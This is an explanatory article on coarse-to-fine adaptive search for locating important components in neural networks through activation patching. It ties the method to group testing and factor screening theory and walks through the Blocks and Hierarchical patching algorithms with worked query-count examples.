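# Coarse-to-fine adaptive search for important components in neural networks

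## What patching a component or a group of components measures

Coarse-to-fine adaptive search finds which internal parts of a neural network cause a given behaviour without testing every part. It is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A researcher overwrites a large set of the network's internal values at once, measures how much the output changes, and searches within the set only if the change is large. Whether this works depends on how much the researcher can infer about the set's members from the change in output.

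### The units of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, for each token position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block that carries information from earlier positions to later ones and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block that works on each position separately. Each block reads the residual stream and adds its output back into it.

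An attention block consists of heads that run in parallel, each drawing on earlier positions in its own pattern. An MLP block consists of neurons, often thousands of them, each producing a single number. The model computes every head and neuron separately at each token position, so one head on a ten-token prompt gives a researcher ten units to test. A layer therefore contains blocks, a block contains heads or neurons, and each head or neuron has one copy per token position. A unit's activation is the set of values it produces on a particular input.

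Here, a component is the smallest unit that the search can return, and the researcher chooses what that unit is. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of ways to find important components with little compute, mostly used small components. In one setting, each neuron at each position was a component. In another, each head's output and its query, key and value vectors were separate components, again at each position. A coarser analysis could treat a whole layer as one component.

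### Patching one component

Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run of the model with its activation from a run on a different input. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) reports little consensus in the literature on how to carry it out. The basic procedure is widely shared, though, and one of the prompt pairs of Kramár and colleagues illustrates it.

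The clean prompt has two lines, "City: Barcelona" and "Country:", and the right continuation is "Spain". The corrupted prompt has Beijing in place of Barcelona, and its continuation is "China". The researcher runs the model on the Beijing prompt and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Barcelona prompt, but overwrites one component, say a single neuron at the position of the city's name, with its saved Beijing value. The model computes everything downstream of that neuron from the altered value. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, the neuron carried information about the city that the model needed.

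An output metric measures how much less likely the patch makes the correct answer. Kramár and colleagues used the negative log probability of the correct token. To take invented figures, if the model gives "Spain" a probability of 0.9 in the clean run and 0.45 in the patched run, the metric rises from about 0.11 to 0.80, so the effect of the patch is 0.69. The main alternative is the logit difference, which here would be the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "China". Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, partly because it is unaffected by anything that raises both scores equally. However, as Kramár and colleagues point out, it depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks, and sometimes there is no single natural choice.

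Patching identifies a component as important only if it matters to the difference between two particular inputs. Both prompts here ask for a country, so a component that represents "a country's name comes next" has much the same activation in both runs, and patching it changes little, however much the model relies on it. The prompts are also identical up to the city's name. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so every activation at a token before that name is the same in both runs and has a patching effect of exactly zero.

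### Noising and denoising

The procedure just described is called noising. It patches activations from the corrupted input into the run on the clean input to see which patches break the behaviour. Denoising patches activations from the clean input into the run on the corrupted input to see which patches restore the behaviour. Roughly, noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient.

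Noising and denoising can identify different components as important. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high score for "Prize". With random words as the corrupted input, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words (the vectors that represent them at the model's input), because losing any one of these breaks the completion. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's clean activation doesn't restore the completion, because "Peace" is still missing, whereas the neuron's clean activation already reflects everything upstream of it.

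In trained models, the gap between a component's noising and denoising effects can be small or very large. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus a term for how much the component's contribution depends on activations in the rest of the model. The paper also ranks attention heads by each effect. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that much of this literature uses, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.996 on a task about singular and plural verbs, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ by one word. On indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "John gave the bag to" with the right name, the correlation was only 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium when the corrupted prompts differed more from the clean ones. Which components rank as important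 therefore depends partly on the direction of patching. Noising is the default, and "effect" below means the noising effect.

### From one component to a group

Write L for the output metric, taken as a loss, so that higher values mean worse performance. The individual effect of a component n on a prompt pair is

I(n) = L(clean run with n patched) − L(clean run).

A positive I(n) means the patch made the model perform worse. Some components have a negative I(n) because their normal activity makes the right answer less likely, so Kramár and colleagues rank components by the absolute value of I(n). For a behaviour that shows up across many prompt pairs, they average I(n) over the pairs first.

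Nothing in the definition requires n to be a single component. For a group S,

I(S) = L(clean run with every member of S patched) − L(clean run),

where the researcher overwrites all the members in the same run. Each measurement of this kind is a query (not to be confused with the query vectors inside attention heads). On a single prompt pair a query costs about one forward pass, meaning one run of the model from input to output, and it costs that whether S holds one neuron or a million. All the savings of coarse-to-fine search come from this.

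The difficulty is that I(S) need not be the sum of the individual effects. When a researcher patches an early head alone, later heads see the altered residual stream and may respond to it. When the early head and a later one are both in S, the later head cannot respond, because the patch overwrites its activation too. The group patch is a different intervention from its members' patches laid end to end. For two components a and b, the interaction is whatever is left over:

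σ(a, b) = I({a, b}) − I(a) − I(b).

If σ(a, b) is positive, the two patches together do more than their separate effects would suggest, and if it is negative they do less. Kramár and colleagues build a simple model of groups out of these terms:

I(S) = (sum of I(n) over all n in S) + (sum of σ(a, b) over all pairs in S),

with each pair counted once. Additivity is the case where the interaction terms vanish and the group effect is just the sum of the individual effects.

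The pairwise formula is an approximation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the exact decomposition has a term for every subset of two or more components. The term for three components is their joint effect minus their individual effects and the three pairwise interactions, and the terms for larger subsets follow the same pattern. A group of ten has 45 pairs but 1,013 subsets of two or more, so measuring every term is impractical for large groups. The pairwise model is useful because it is the simplest one that allows non-additive effects.

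Additivity is plausible as a rough guide. Blocks add their outputs into the residual stream, and the logits are close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so contributions that go straight to the output roughly add up. Heimersheim and Nanda report that most patching effects are linear and additive when measured in logits. Some apparent interaction is due to the metric. Suppose that only two answers are possible, that the clean logit difference is 4, and that patching either of two components lowers it by 2. Measured in logit difference, the effects are 2 each and 4 together, so they are additive. Measured in negative log probability, they are about 0.11 each and 0.68 together. The joint effect exceeds the sum only because log probability is nearly flat when the model is confident and steeper when it isn't.

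Contributions that pass through later layers do not generally add up, because those layers are nonlinear. For a single component, Vaidvanathan and colleagues bound the interaction with the rest of the model by a product of three quantities: how much the patch changes the component's output, how much the change of input changes everything that bypasses the component, and the curvature of the downstream computation. The first two are small when the prompts are similar. When the prompts are less similar, additivity can fail badly. In their experiments on GPT-2 small, patching the 26 heads of a known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 and patching the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, but patching all 144 lowered it by 3.68, not the 6.19 that additivity predicts.

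Even if the members' effects add perfectly, a group of important components can have a small I(S), because effects of opposite sign can cancel. The effects must roughly add and mostly share a sign for a small I(S) to imply that every member is unimportant.

### The cost of testing every component

Instead of patching groups, one can patch each component separately, which works fine for coarse units. For example, patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at all positions at once takes only 144 forward passes per prompt pair, so an adaptive search is unnecessary.

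The number of passes grows quickly with finer units, longer prompts and larger models. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Kramár and colleagues put the number of neuron components at 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. At a thousand passes per second, patching each of them would take about a month for one prompt pair. One of their test sets, a reduced version of indirect object identification, has 120 pairs, which would take about ten years at the same rate.

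One way out is to replace the measurement with an estimate. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a fast stand-in for activation patching, assumes that the output metric responds linearly to a small change in any activation. The estimated effect of patching n is then

(activation of n on the corrupted input − activation of n on the clean input) · (gradient of L with respect to n in the clean run),

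where the gradient is the rate at which L changes as the activation changes, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The two sets of activations take one forward pass each, and one backward pass, the standard procedure for computing gradients, yields the gradient for every component at once. So two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all 2.7 billion neurons. Nanda puts the speed-up at about 30,000 times for the GPT-2 XL heads above. These are estimates, though, and a researcher who wants to rely on one follows it with verification, which means patching that component by itself to measure its true effect.

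Coarse-to-fine search still uses real patching but reduces the number of queries. It patches large groups first, splits those with large effects into smaller groups, patches those, and continues down to single components. It discards groups with small effects or leaves them until last. Nanda mentions in passing a version that patches each head across all positions together, then patches positions separately only for the heads that turn out to matter. The search assumes that a group with little effect contains no important components. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which applies the same kind of search to regions of enormous images, makes this assumption too, but explicitly warns that redundancy and interactions can make it false.

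## Group testing and factor screening: how testing in groups saves tests

The assumption that a group with little effect contains nothing important comes from group testing, a branch of statistics that began with blood tests. The assumption is close to true for blood. If a laboratory mixes samples from several people and finds no trace of a disease, it can clear all of them at once. Statisticians use group testing theory to calculate how many tests this saves. Factor screening, developed later for experiments with many inputs, uses a measured change in an output instead of a yes/no result. This makes it much closer to patching, but it needs stronger assumptions.

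### Dorfman's two-stage scheme

In the early 1940s the United States tested every military draftee for syphilis, which took one laboratory analysis per man. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed pooling the blood of several men and analysing the pool. If the pool is negative, everyone in it is cleared with one analysis. If it is positive, the laboratory analyses each man's blood separately. The scheme works because the test can detect one infected sample mixed with many healthy ones.

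The saving follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that any one man has the infection, independently of the others, and let g be the size of a pool. A pool is clean with probability (1 − p)^g, so it is positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)^g. Each pool costs one test, plus g more if it is positive. Dividing the expected cost of a pool by g gives

expected tests per person = 1/g + 1 − (1 − p)^g.

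Larger pools shrink the first term but test positive more often, which raises the rest. For p = 0.01, the best size is g = 11. Then 1/g is about 0.091 and 0.99^11 is about 0.895, so the expected number of tests per person is 0.091 + 0.105, or about 0.196. This is about a fifth of the number needed to test everyone individually. Pools of 5 would need about 0.25 tests per person and pools of 30 about 0.29, so the exact size matters only moderately.

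According to Dorfman, group testing is worthwhile only when the defect is rare and testing a group takes less effort than testing its members separately. Patching meets the second condition because a query takes the same amount of compute whatever the size of the group.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, which gives 36,864 neurons to test if the researcher patches each one at every token position at once. Suppose that ten of them are important for some behaviour, meaning that their individual effects exceed a cut-off, and that, for now, a group patch works like a blood test. With groups of 61 neurons, Dorfman's scheme takes 605 group tests. In the worst case, the ten important neurons are in ten different groups, which adds 610 individual tests, for a total of 1,215. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) show in *Group Testing* that the best group size for finding k important items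 among n is about √(n/k), and that the worst case then takes about 2√(nk) tests.

### Splitting a group repeatedly

Dorfman's scheme tests every member of a positive group, even though most of them are usually clean. Binary splitting finds the important member by halving instead:

1. Test the whole set. If the result is negative, stop.
2. If it is positive, test one half of the set. If that half is positive, keep it. If it is negative, keep the other half, which must contain an important item.
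3. Go on halving in the same way until one item is left. That item is important.
4. Remove it and start again with everything else.

Suppose that neuron 6 is the only important one of eight. A test of all eight is positive. A test of neurons 1 to 4 is negative, so at least one of neurons 5 to 8 must be important, and the search splits that group without testing it. A test of 5 and 6 is positive and a test of 5 alone is negative, so 6 is important. One more test, on the other seven neurons, confirms that none of them is important.

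Finding each important item takes at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ tests after the opening one, where the brackets mean rounding up. *Adaptive Group Testing on Networks with Community Structure* (2021) gives the resulting upper bound for k important items as k⌈log₂ n⌉ + k + 1 tests. For the ten neurons, this is 10 × 16 + 10 + 1 = 171. The procedure can be run without knowing k in advance, which is convenient for patching, where k is unknown.

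When one half tests negative in step 2, the search treats the other half as positive without testing it. This is safe for blood samples but not for patching, because the effect of the whole set might come from two redundant components. Patching either one changes little because the other still performs the same function, so if they are in different halves, neither half has much effect. Binary splitting would then keep halving a set in which no single neuron has a large effect, and would return whichever neuron was left.

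*The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) points out that binary splitting also wastes tests when there are several important items, because it starts each round with sets that almost certainly contain one. If ten important neurons are scattered at random, half of the model's neurons will include at least one of them about 999 times in 1,000, so a researcher learns almost nothing from testing that half.

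Hwang's generalized binary splitting starts with smaller groups, whose size is a power of two that depends on n and k. For the ten neurons the size is 2,048, and such a group has a 43% chance of being positive, which is close to even. A negative result rules out all 2,048 neurons, and after a positive result, 11 more tests find an important one. *Small-Error Cascaded Group Testing* (McMorrow, Karamchandani and Jaggi, 2026) puts the total at log₂ C(n, k) + k tests, or about 140 here, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Choosing the group size requires at least a rough idea of k.

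### The information bound

No scheme could do much better than 140 with yes/no tests. A series of T such tests has 2^T possible sequences of results. A procedure that always finds the right set needs a different sequence for every set that could be the right one, so 2^T must be at least C(n, k), which means

T ≥ log₂ C(n, k).

There are about 2^129.9 ways to choose ten neurons from 36,864, so any procedure needs at least 130 tests, even if it uses earlier results to choose later groups. Accepting some risk of error barely reduces this number. Aldridge and colleagues show that if every set of k items out of n is equally likely, the probability of finding the right set with T tests is at most 2^T / C(n, k). With 120 tests, a procedure would therefore find the right ten neurons at most about once in a thousand times.

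Prior knowledge helps, because the minimum number of tests depends on how many sets of neurons are possible. If the researcher knew that all ten neurons were in the same layer, but not which layer, the minimum would drop from 130 to 98.

In binary splitting each test depends on the last, but if the groups are fixed beforehand, a researcher can run many forward passes in parallel. Aldridge and colleagues describe a scheme with r rounds that runs all the tests in a round at once and needs at most about r·k·(n/k)^(1/r) tests. Two rounds give Dorfman's scheme. For the ten neurons, three rounds take about 463 tests and four take about 312, so a few rounds of splitting achieve most of the saving. Laboratories faced a similar trade-off during the Covid-19 pandemic, when each round of testing was slow, and they mostly used Dorfman's two rounds. A single round needs many more tests if the result must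 be certain, because the number of tests then grows roughly with the square of k. If a small probability of error is acceptable and important items are rare enough, single-round designs can approach the information bound in very large problems.

### When important items are common

The saving shrinks as important items become more common, faster for some schemes than for others. The table applies the formulas above to GPT-2 small's neurons, with worst-case counts for the three group schemes.

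| Scheme | 10 important neurons | 1,000 important neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each neuron | 36,864 | 36,864 |
| Dorfman's two stages | 1,215 | 12,144 |
| Binary splitting | 171 | 17,001 |
| Generalized binary splitting | about 140 | about 7,620 |
| Information bound | 130 | about 6,620 |

With 1,000 important neurons, under 3% of the total, plain binary splitting has a worse guarantee than Dorfman's much simpler scheme. From about 2,170 important neurons, or 6%, its guarantee is no better than testing every neuron. Dorfman's scheme still saves tests at higher rates. According to Dorfman's table, the best pool size requires 43% as many tests as individual testing when 5% of the population is infected, 72% when 15% is infected, and 99% when 30% is infected.

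Group testing stops saving tests when too many items are important. If each item is important independently with probability p, no scheme beats individual testing on average once p reaches about 0.382, according to Aldridge and colleagues. At that point, a test of two items stops being more informative than a test of one. Mathematicians have also proved that individual testing minimizes the worst-case number of tests once 36.9% of items are important, and they conjecture that this is already true at one third.

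In patching, the number of important components, k, depends partly on the researcher. Most components that differ between the two runs can have some effect, and the researcher decides how large an effect must be to count. With a stricter cut-off, fewer components count as important and the search needs fewer tests, but the researcher learns less about the model.

### Tests that return a sum

A patching query returns a number, and reducing it to yes or no discards most of the information. The simplest theory of numerical results is quantitative group testing, where each test returns the number of important items in the group. Suppose a test of 100 items returns 3 and a test of the first 50 returns 1. The other 50 must then contain two important items, so there is no need to test them as a group. With yes/no tests, both results would be positive, and we still wouldn't know whether the second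 half contained any important items.

A test that returns a count from 0 to k has k + 1 possible results, so it can yield up to log₂(k + 1) bits of information instead of one. For ten important neurons this is about 3.5 bits, which lowers the minimum from the counting argument from 130 tests to 38.

It is still unclear how much choosing these tests adaptively helps. For designs fixed in advance, the minimum in large problems is about (2k / log k) · log(n/k) tests, while for adaptive designs, the counting argument shows only that at least half that many are needed. The difference arises because the number of important items in a group fixed beforehand varies within a range of order √k, rather than from 0 to k, so each test yields about half the bits it could. An adaptive method could in principle pick groups with less predictable counts, but in the 2026 edition of their survey, Aldridge and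 colleagues still list as open whether adaptivity provably helps.

*Learning to Ask* (Soleymani and Javidi, 2025) gives numerical evidence that adaptive testing needs fewer tests than non-adaptive testing, at least in small problems. The method divides the items into k groups, counts the important items in each, and then halves all the groups repeatedly. Each halving requires only the counts in the k left halves, because subtraction gives the counts in the right halves. A transformer trained on millions of example searches picks which left halves to test together, given the results so far. With two important items, the method needed 1.26 tests per halving on average, which equals the adaptive lower bound and is half the non-adaptive figure of 2.52. With eight, it needed 4.30, compared with 5.05 for non-adaptive designs and a lower bound of 2.52. The advantage over non-adaptive designs therefore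 fell from 50% with two important items to about 15% with eight. These are simulations with exact counts, so they don't show what happens in large problems.

The figure of 38 tests is for counts, so it doesn't apply to patching effects. Even if effects add perfectly, a query returns a sum of unknown quantities of different sizes, some of them negative. This problem is closer to compressed sensing, which recovers a list of numbers, most of them zero, from measurements that add up different combinations of them. Quantitative group testing is the special case where every number is 0 or 1.

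### Screening factors in simulation experiments

Dorfman's paper ends with a version of his scheme for measured quantities. Suppose a buyer wants to reject every batch of a chemical whose impurity exceeds some limit. The impurity of a pool of g equal samples is the average of the samples' impurities. Impurities are never negative, so one bad batch is enough to raise the average above 1/g of the limit. The buyer can therefore catch every bad batch by retesting the members of any pool above that threshold. Many slightly impure batches can also raise a pool above it, so some retests find nothing. Dorfman notes that the scheme saves tests only if the limit is well above the impurity of most batches.

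In patching, a group's effect behaves more like the sum of its members' effects than their average, so the cut-off need not shrink as the group grows. But a group of 2,000 neurons with an effect of 0.001 each can have an effect of 2 even though none of them is important. Patching effects can also be negative and cancel positive ones in the same group, so group testing no longer guarantees finding every important component.

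Watson brought Dorfman's idea to designed experiments in 1961. Morris's *An Overview of Group Factor Screening* describes how later authors relaxed some of Watson's strict assumptions. A factor is an input that the experimenter can set to a low or a high level, such as a temperature. In group screening, the experimenter treats each group of factors as a single factor, moving all its members from low to high together, and then individually tests only the members of groups with a clear effect. In patching, each component is a factor, its clean activation is the low level, and its corrupted activation is the high level. The change in the experiment's output is then the group effect I(S).

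Bettonvil and Kleijnen (1997) replaced the two stages with repeated halving, in a method called sequential bifurcation. They designed it for simulation models with as many as 300 factors, only a few of which matter. If the factors are numbered from 1 to n, and y(j) is the output when factors 1 to j are high and the rest are low, then the effect of factors i + 1 to j is y(j) − y(i). The first two runs give y(0) and y(n). If these differ enough, a third run gives y(n/2), which is enough to calculate the effects of both halves by subtraction. The method discards any group with a small effect and splits the others.

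Suppose there are eight factors, factor 3 raises the output by 5, factor 6 raises it by 2, and the others do nothing. If y(0) = 10, then y(8) = 17. Measuring y(4) gives 15, so the first four factors have a joint effect of 5 and the last four a joint effect of 2. Next, y(2) = 10 shows that factors 1 and 2 have no effect, and y(3) = 15 identifies factor 3. Two more runs, for y(6) and y(5), identify factor 6. The total is seven runs, against nine for changing one factor at a time, so the method saves little with eight factors. For ten important factors among 36,864, the same procedure takes at most 137 runs, provided the other factors have no effect at all. This is slightly better than generalized binary splitting, and it doesn't require knowing k.

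Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson applied the method to a simulated supply chain for an Ericsson factory in Sweden, with 92 factors. Because the simulation was noisy, they ran each of 21 combinations of factor levels five times. From these 105 runs, they obtained a shortlist of the 11 most important factors. Changing one factor at a time with the same repetition would have taken 465 runs.

*Factor screening for simulation with multiple responses*, by Shi, Kleijnen and Liu, lists three assumptions under which this works well. The first is that a second-order polynomial approximates the output adequately, much as in the pairwise model that Kramár and colleagues use for patching. Kleijnen and colleagues add that the method works best when the response is close to purely additive. One reason is that it measures the effect of the second half of a group, S₂, while the first half, S₁, is already at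 its high level. In patching terms, it measures I(S₁ ∪ S₂) − I(S₁), which in the pairwise model is I(S₂) plus every interaction between a member of S₁ and a member of S₂.

The second assumption is that the experimenter knows the direction of every individual effect. Someone who understands a supply chain often knows whether a change in a factor will raise or lower the cost. They can then define each factor's "high" level as the one that raises the cost, so that all the effects are positive and cannot cancel. A patching researcher cannot do this, because the corrupted prompt fixes the patched activation, and the sign of its effect is unknown until someone measures or estimates it.

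The third assumption is that two factors without important individual effects have no important interaction. A stricter version, strong effect heredity, allows interactions only between factors that both have individual effects. *Screening Strategies in the Presence of Interactions* reports that strong heredity fails quite often in practice, and recommends including two-factor interactions from the first stage of an experiment. The third assumption can still hold when strong heredity fails, because it allows an interaction when only one of the two factors has an individual effect. Redundancy in a neural network does violate the third assumption. If two heads back each other up perfectly, neither has an individual effect, and their entire joint effect is interaction.

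More recent work does not require knowing the signs of the effects. Hellsten, Hvarfner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Axis-Aligned Subspaces for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Group Testing*, look for the few inputs that matter to an expensive, noisy function. They start from a default setting, shift a group of inputs by random amounts, and measure the change in the output. They expect this change to look like noise if the group contains no active input, and to come from a wider distribution centred on zero if it contains at least one, so a fall counts as much as a rise. After each test they update the probability that each input is active and choose the next group to be as informative as possible. To estimate the noise, they need an upper limit on the number of active inputs.

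Two inputs can still cancel in this method, but they are unlikely to do so repeatedly because the shifts are random. Patching on a single prompt pair instead replaces each component with the same value every time, so repeating a query on a group whose effects cancel gives the same misleading result.

### Which assumptions patching meets

| Assumption | Where it is needed | In patching |
|---|---|---|
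| Testing a group costs no more than testing one item | All the group methods | Met: one forward pass per prompt pair |
| Important items are rare | All the group methods | Depends on the size of the components and the cut-off |
| Repeating a test gives the same result | Noiseless group testing | Met for one prompt pair; an average over sampled pairs varies with the sample |
| A group with an important member always tests positive | Yes/no group testing | Broken: opposite effects or a negative interaction can bring the group effect close to zero |
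| A group without one always tests negative | Yes/no group testing | Broken: small effects can add up, and redundant components can have a large joint effect |
| A result is the sum of the members' values | Quantitative group testing; approximately, sequential bifurcation | Sometimes roughly true, especially with similar prompts and a logit-based metric |
| Every important item contributes the same amount | Quantitative group testing | Broken |
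| The direction of every effect is known | Sequential bifurcation | Broken |
| Factors without individual effects do not interact | Sequential bifurcation | Broken by redundancy |

The query counts in this section are a reasonable guide to how many queries a search might need when important components are rare, because the assumptions that let group testing save tests mostly hold. But the guarantee of finding every important component doesn't carry over, since most of the assumptions that make it safe to discard a group fail. Researchers in both fields have worked on some of these failures. Aldridge and colleagues mention models with "inhibitors", items that hide an important item when they are in the same test, and models where only particular combinations of items give a positive result. Simulation researchers can pair each run with a mirrored one to remove the bias from two-factor interactions.

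## The hierarchical patching algorithm, step by step

Kramár and colleagues describe two patching searches, Blocks and Hierarchical, which work much like Dorfman's two stages and repeated splitting. The main difference is that both searches rank groups by the size of their effects, rather than sorting them into positive and negative, and work down the ranking until they have made M queries. A researcher therefore has to choose M, but not a cut-off for what counts as a large effect.

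### Blocks

Blocks works on one prompt pair and needs a block size g as well as the budget:

1. Shuffle the n components and deal them into ⌈n/g⌉ blocks of nearly equal size.
2. Patch each block as a whole and record the absolute value of its effect.
3. Take the block with the largest value and patch each of its members separately.
4. Go on to the block with the next largest value, and so on, until the budget runs out.

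The output is a list of the components that the search patched individually, with the absolute value of each one's effect. Because patching measures these effects directly, they need no separate verification. If a component isn't in the list, the researcher knows only that its block ranked too low to be searched within the budget.

The published pseudocode seems to contain two errors. It starts the count of spent queries at M minus the number of blocks, when it should start at the number of blocks. As written, it would allow only as many individual queries as there are blocks, whatever the budget. The formula that assigns components to blocks also has an extra factor of the block size.

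To estimate the cost, suppose that k components are important, that all other effects are zero, and that no two important components share a block. The search patches n/g blocks and then the g members of k blocks, so it needs about

n/g + kg queries.

The derivative with respect to g is −n/g² + k, which is zero at g = √(n/k). At that value, n/g and kg both equal √(nk), so the total is 2√(nk) queries. These are the same formulas as for Dorfman's scheme, so finding ten important neurons among GPT-2 small's 36,864 again takes about 1,214 queries.

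In practice nobody knows k beforehand. If the researcher picks the block size for c times the true number of important components, the number of queries grows by a factor of (√c + 1/√c)/2. Overestimating or underestimating k by a factor of ten therefore requires about 74% more queries, which is tolerable. Kramár and colleagues tried block sizes of 2, 6, 20, 60 and 250. For the ten neurons, the formula gives about 18,450, 6,200, 2,040, 1,210 and 2,650 queries respectively, so blocks that are much too small add more queries here than blocks that are much too large.

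### Hierarchical

Hierarchical patching nests small blocks inside larger ones, so the search can start on the promising small blocks without first patching all of them. Besides the budget, it takes a branching factor B (the number of sub-blocks in each block) and a number of levels L.

The algorithm first shuffles the components and gives each one an address. The first entry of the address is the number of a top-level block, of which there are ⌈n/B^L⌉. The other L entries are digits from 0 to B − 1, and each of them picks out one sub-block of the block before. A block is then simply the set of all components whose addresses begin the same way. The search itself uses a priority queue, a waiting list from which the algorithm always takes the entry with the highest priority:

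1. Put every top-level block in the queue with infinite priority, so that all of them come before anything else.
2. Take out the block with the highest priority, patch all its members at once, and record the absolute value of the effect. This costs one query.
3. If the block has only one member, add that component and its effect to the output.
4. Otherwise, put its non-empty sub-blocks in the queue. The priority of each sub-block is the smaller of two numbers: the effect just measured, and the priority that the larger block had.
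5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out or the queue is empty.

A sub-block has to take its priority from the blocks that contain it because the search hasn't patched it yet. All the sub-blocks of a block therefore start with the same priority, and a strong block moves its weak sub-blocks forward in the search along with its strong ones. Applied at every level, the rule in step 4 makes a block's priority equal to the smallest effect among all the larger blocks that contain it.

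As in Blocks, the output contains only components that the search has patched individually.

### A search among 81 components

Suppose there are 81 components, B is 3 and L is 4. A single top-level block contains everything, so four digits are enough to identify a component. The component at address 1202 has an effect of 5 and the one at 0012 has an effect of 2. All other effects are zero, and effects add. When several blocks have the same priority, the search takes the one that has waited longest.

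| Queries | Blocks patched | Members in each | Priority | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything | 81 | infinite | 7 |
| 2–4 | 0, 1, 2 | 27 | 7 | 2, 5, 0 |
| 5–7 | 10, 11, 12 | 9 | 5 | 0, 0, 5 |
| 8–10 | 120, 121, 122 | 3 | 5 | 5, 0, 0 |
| 11–13 | 1200, 1201, 1202 | 1 | 5 | 0, 0, 5 |
| 14–16 | 00, 01, 02 | 9 | 2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 17–19 | 000, 001, 002 | 3 | 2 | 0, 2, 0 |
| 20–22 | 0010, 0011, 0012 | 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 2 |

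The search finds the stronger component after 13 queries, one for the whole set and three at each of the four levels. If it were the only important component, those 13 queries would be enough. The other component is in a different third of the set, so the two share only the first four queries, and finding it takes nine more. After 22 queries, every block left in the queue has priority 0.

These counts are upper limits. A search that breaks ties in favour of the newest block can go straight down from each strong block it finds, and with luck it reaches a single important component in five queries. Two important components take fewer queries to find when they are close together, because they share more of the path. If they are in the same block of three, 13 queries find both. The shuffle puts them in different thirds about two times in three, and the average over all placements is about 20.7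 queries.

Real components rarely have effects of exactly zero, and small effects add up in large blocks. If each of the other 79 components had an effect of 0.1, the third of the set with no important components would have an effect of 2.7. The search would then split that third before it patched component 0012, whose immediate block has an effect of only 2.2. This detour adds three queries, for a total of 25.

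### Why the priority rule matters in batches

The trace above runs one query at a time, but the hardware can run many forward passes at once. Kramár and colleagues therefore take several blocks from the queue together and patch each in its own forward pass. With batches of up to eight, the search above needs only five batches. The first two contain one block and three blocks, because the queue holds nothing else. The next three are full, each with three blocks on the way to the stronger component, three on the way to the weaker one, and two of priority 0. Batching raises the number of queries from 22 to 28 but reduces the number of sequential rounds from 22 to five.

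Filling batches this way means the search sometimes patches a block long before its turn. Suppose one of the priority-0 blocks in the third batch turns out to have an effect of 6, which an effect of −6 elsewhere in the same third had cancelled out. If priority depended only on the effect of the block immediately above, its sub-blocks would enter the queue with priority 6. They would take three of the eight places in the next batch, and one of the blocks on the way to component 0012 would be left for a later batch. With large batches, many such blocks could move ahead in the queue, and the order of the search would depend heavily on the batch size.

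The rule in step 4 prevents this by giving the new sub-blocks the same priority of 0 that their larger block had. When the search takes one block at a time, the rule changes almost nothing, because the search reaches a block only when nothing with a higher priority is left in the queue. Apart from ties, the sub-blocks would come next anyway.

According to Kramár and colleagues, the rule ensures that the search reaches every block at most L batches later than it would with a batch size of one. We can see why by following one block, X. Until the search patches X, the queue holds either X or a larger block that contains it. If the search patches that block in a given round, it moves one level closer to X, which can happen only about L times. If it doesn't, the batch must be full of blocks with at least the same priority, which a search with a batch size of one would also have patched before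 X. The argument requires a block's priority to depend only on the effects of the blocks that contain it, and not on when the search patched them.

A strong block inside a weak one is a sign that effects are cancelling, but under this rule, a search that happens to find one doesn't follow it up until that block's turn comes. A researcher who worries more about cancellation than about a predictable order might reasonably drop the rule.

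### Branching factor and levels

Suppose again that only one component has an effect. There are log_B(n) levels between the whole set and a single component, and at each level the search patches up to B sub-blocks, so the cost is about

B · log_B(n) = (B / ln B) · ln n queries.

The derivative of B / ln B is (ln B − 1)/(ln B)², which is zero when B = e, or about 2.72. The best whole number is 3, where B / ln B is about 2.73. It is about 2.89 at both B = 2 and B = 4, so choosing between these three makes little difference, but it rises to 4.34 at B = 10. Kramár and colleagues used B = 3 for this reason, without tuning it. They tuned the number of levels, trying values from 2 to 12.

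For 36,864 neurons, the formula gives about 29 queries for one important neuron, so ten need at most about 290 if their paths have nothing in common. They necessarily share the top of the tree, though. With ten levels under a single top-level block, the search splits at most 1, 3 and 9 blocks at the first three levels and at most ten at each of the other seven. The total is therefore at most

1 + 3 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 7 × 10) = 250 queries.

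Blocks needs about 1,214 for the same task, nearly five times as many.

Starting from the whole set is slightly wasteful, as it is in binary splitting. With seven levels, the search starts from 17 top-level blocks of about 2,170 neurons each and needs at most 227 queries. With six, it starts from 51 blocks and needs at most 231. Using too few levels is much worse, since the search must first patch every top-level block. Four levels take up to 576 queries and two take up to 4,156. Using too many levels does little harm, because the search skips empty sub-blocks and stops splitting when only one component is left.

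Small effects elsewhere raise these figures, as they did among the 81 components. Suppose each of the ten neurons has an effect of 1 and every other neuron has an effect of 0.001 in the same direction. Any block with more than a thousand neurons then has an effect above 1, so the search splits it whether or not it contains any of the ten. The measurements help choose which blocks to split only once the blocks have about 455 neurons or fewer. With ten levels, the search needs about 300 queries, which is still far fewer than Blocks needs.

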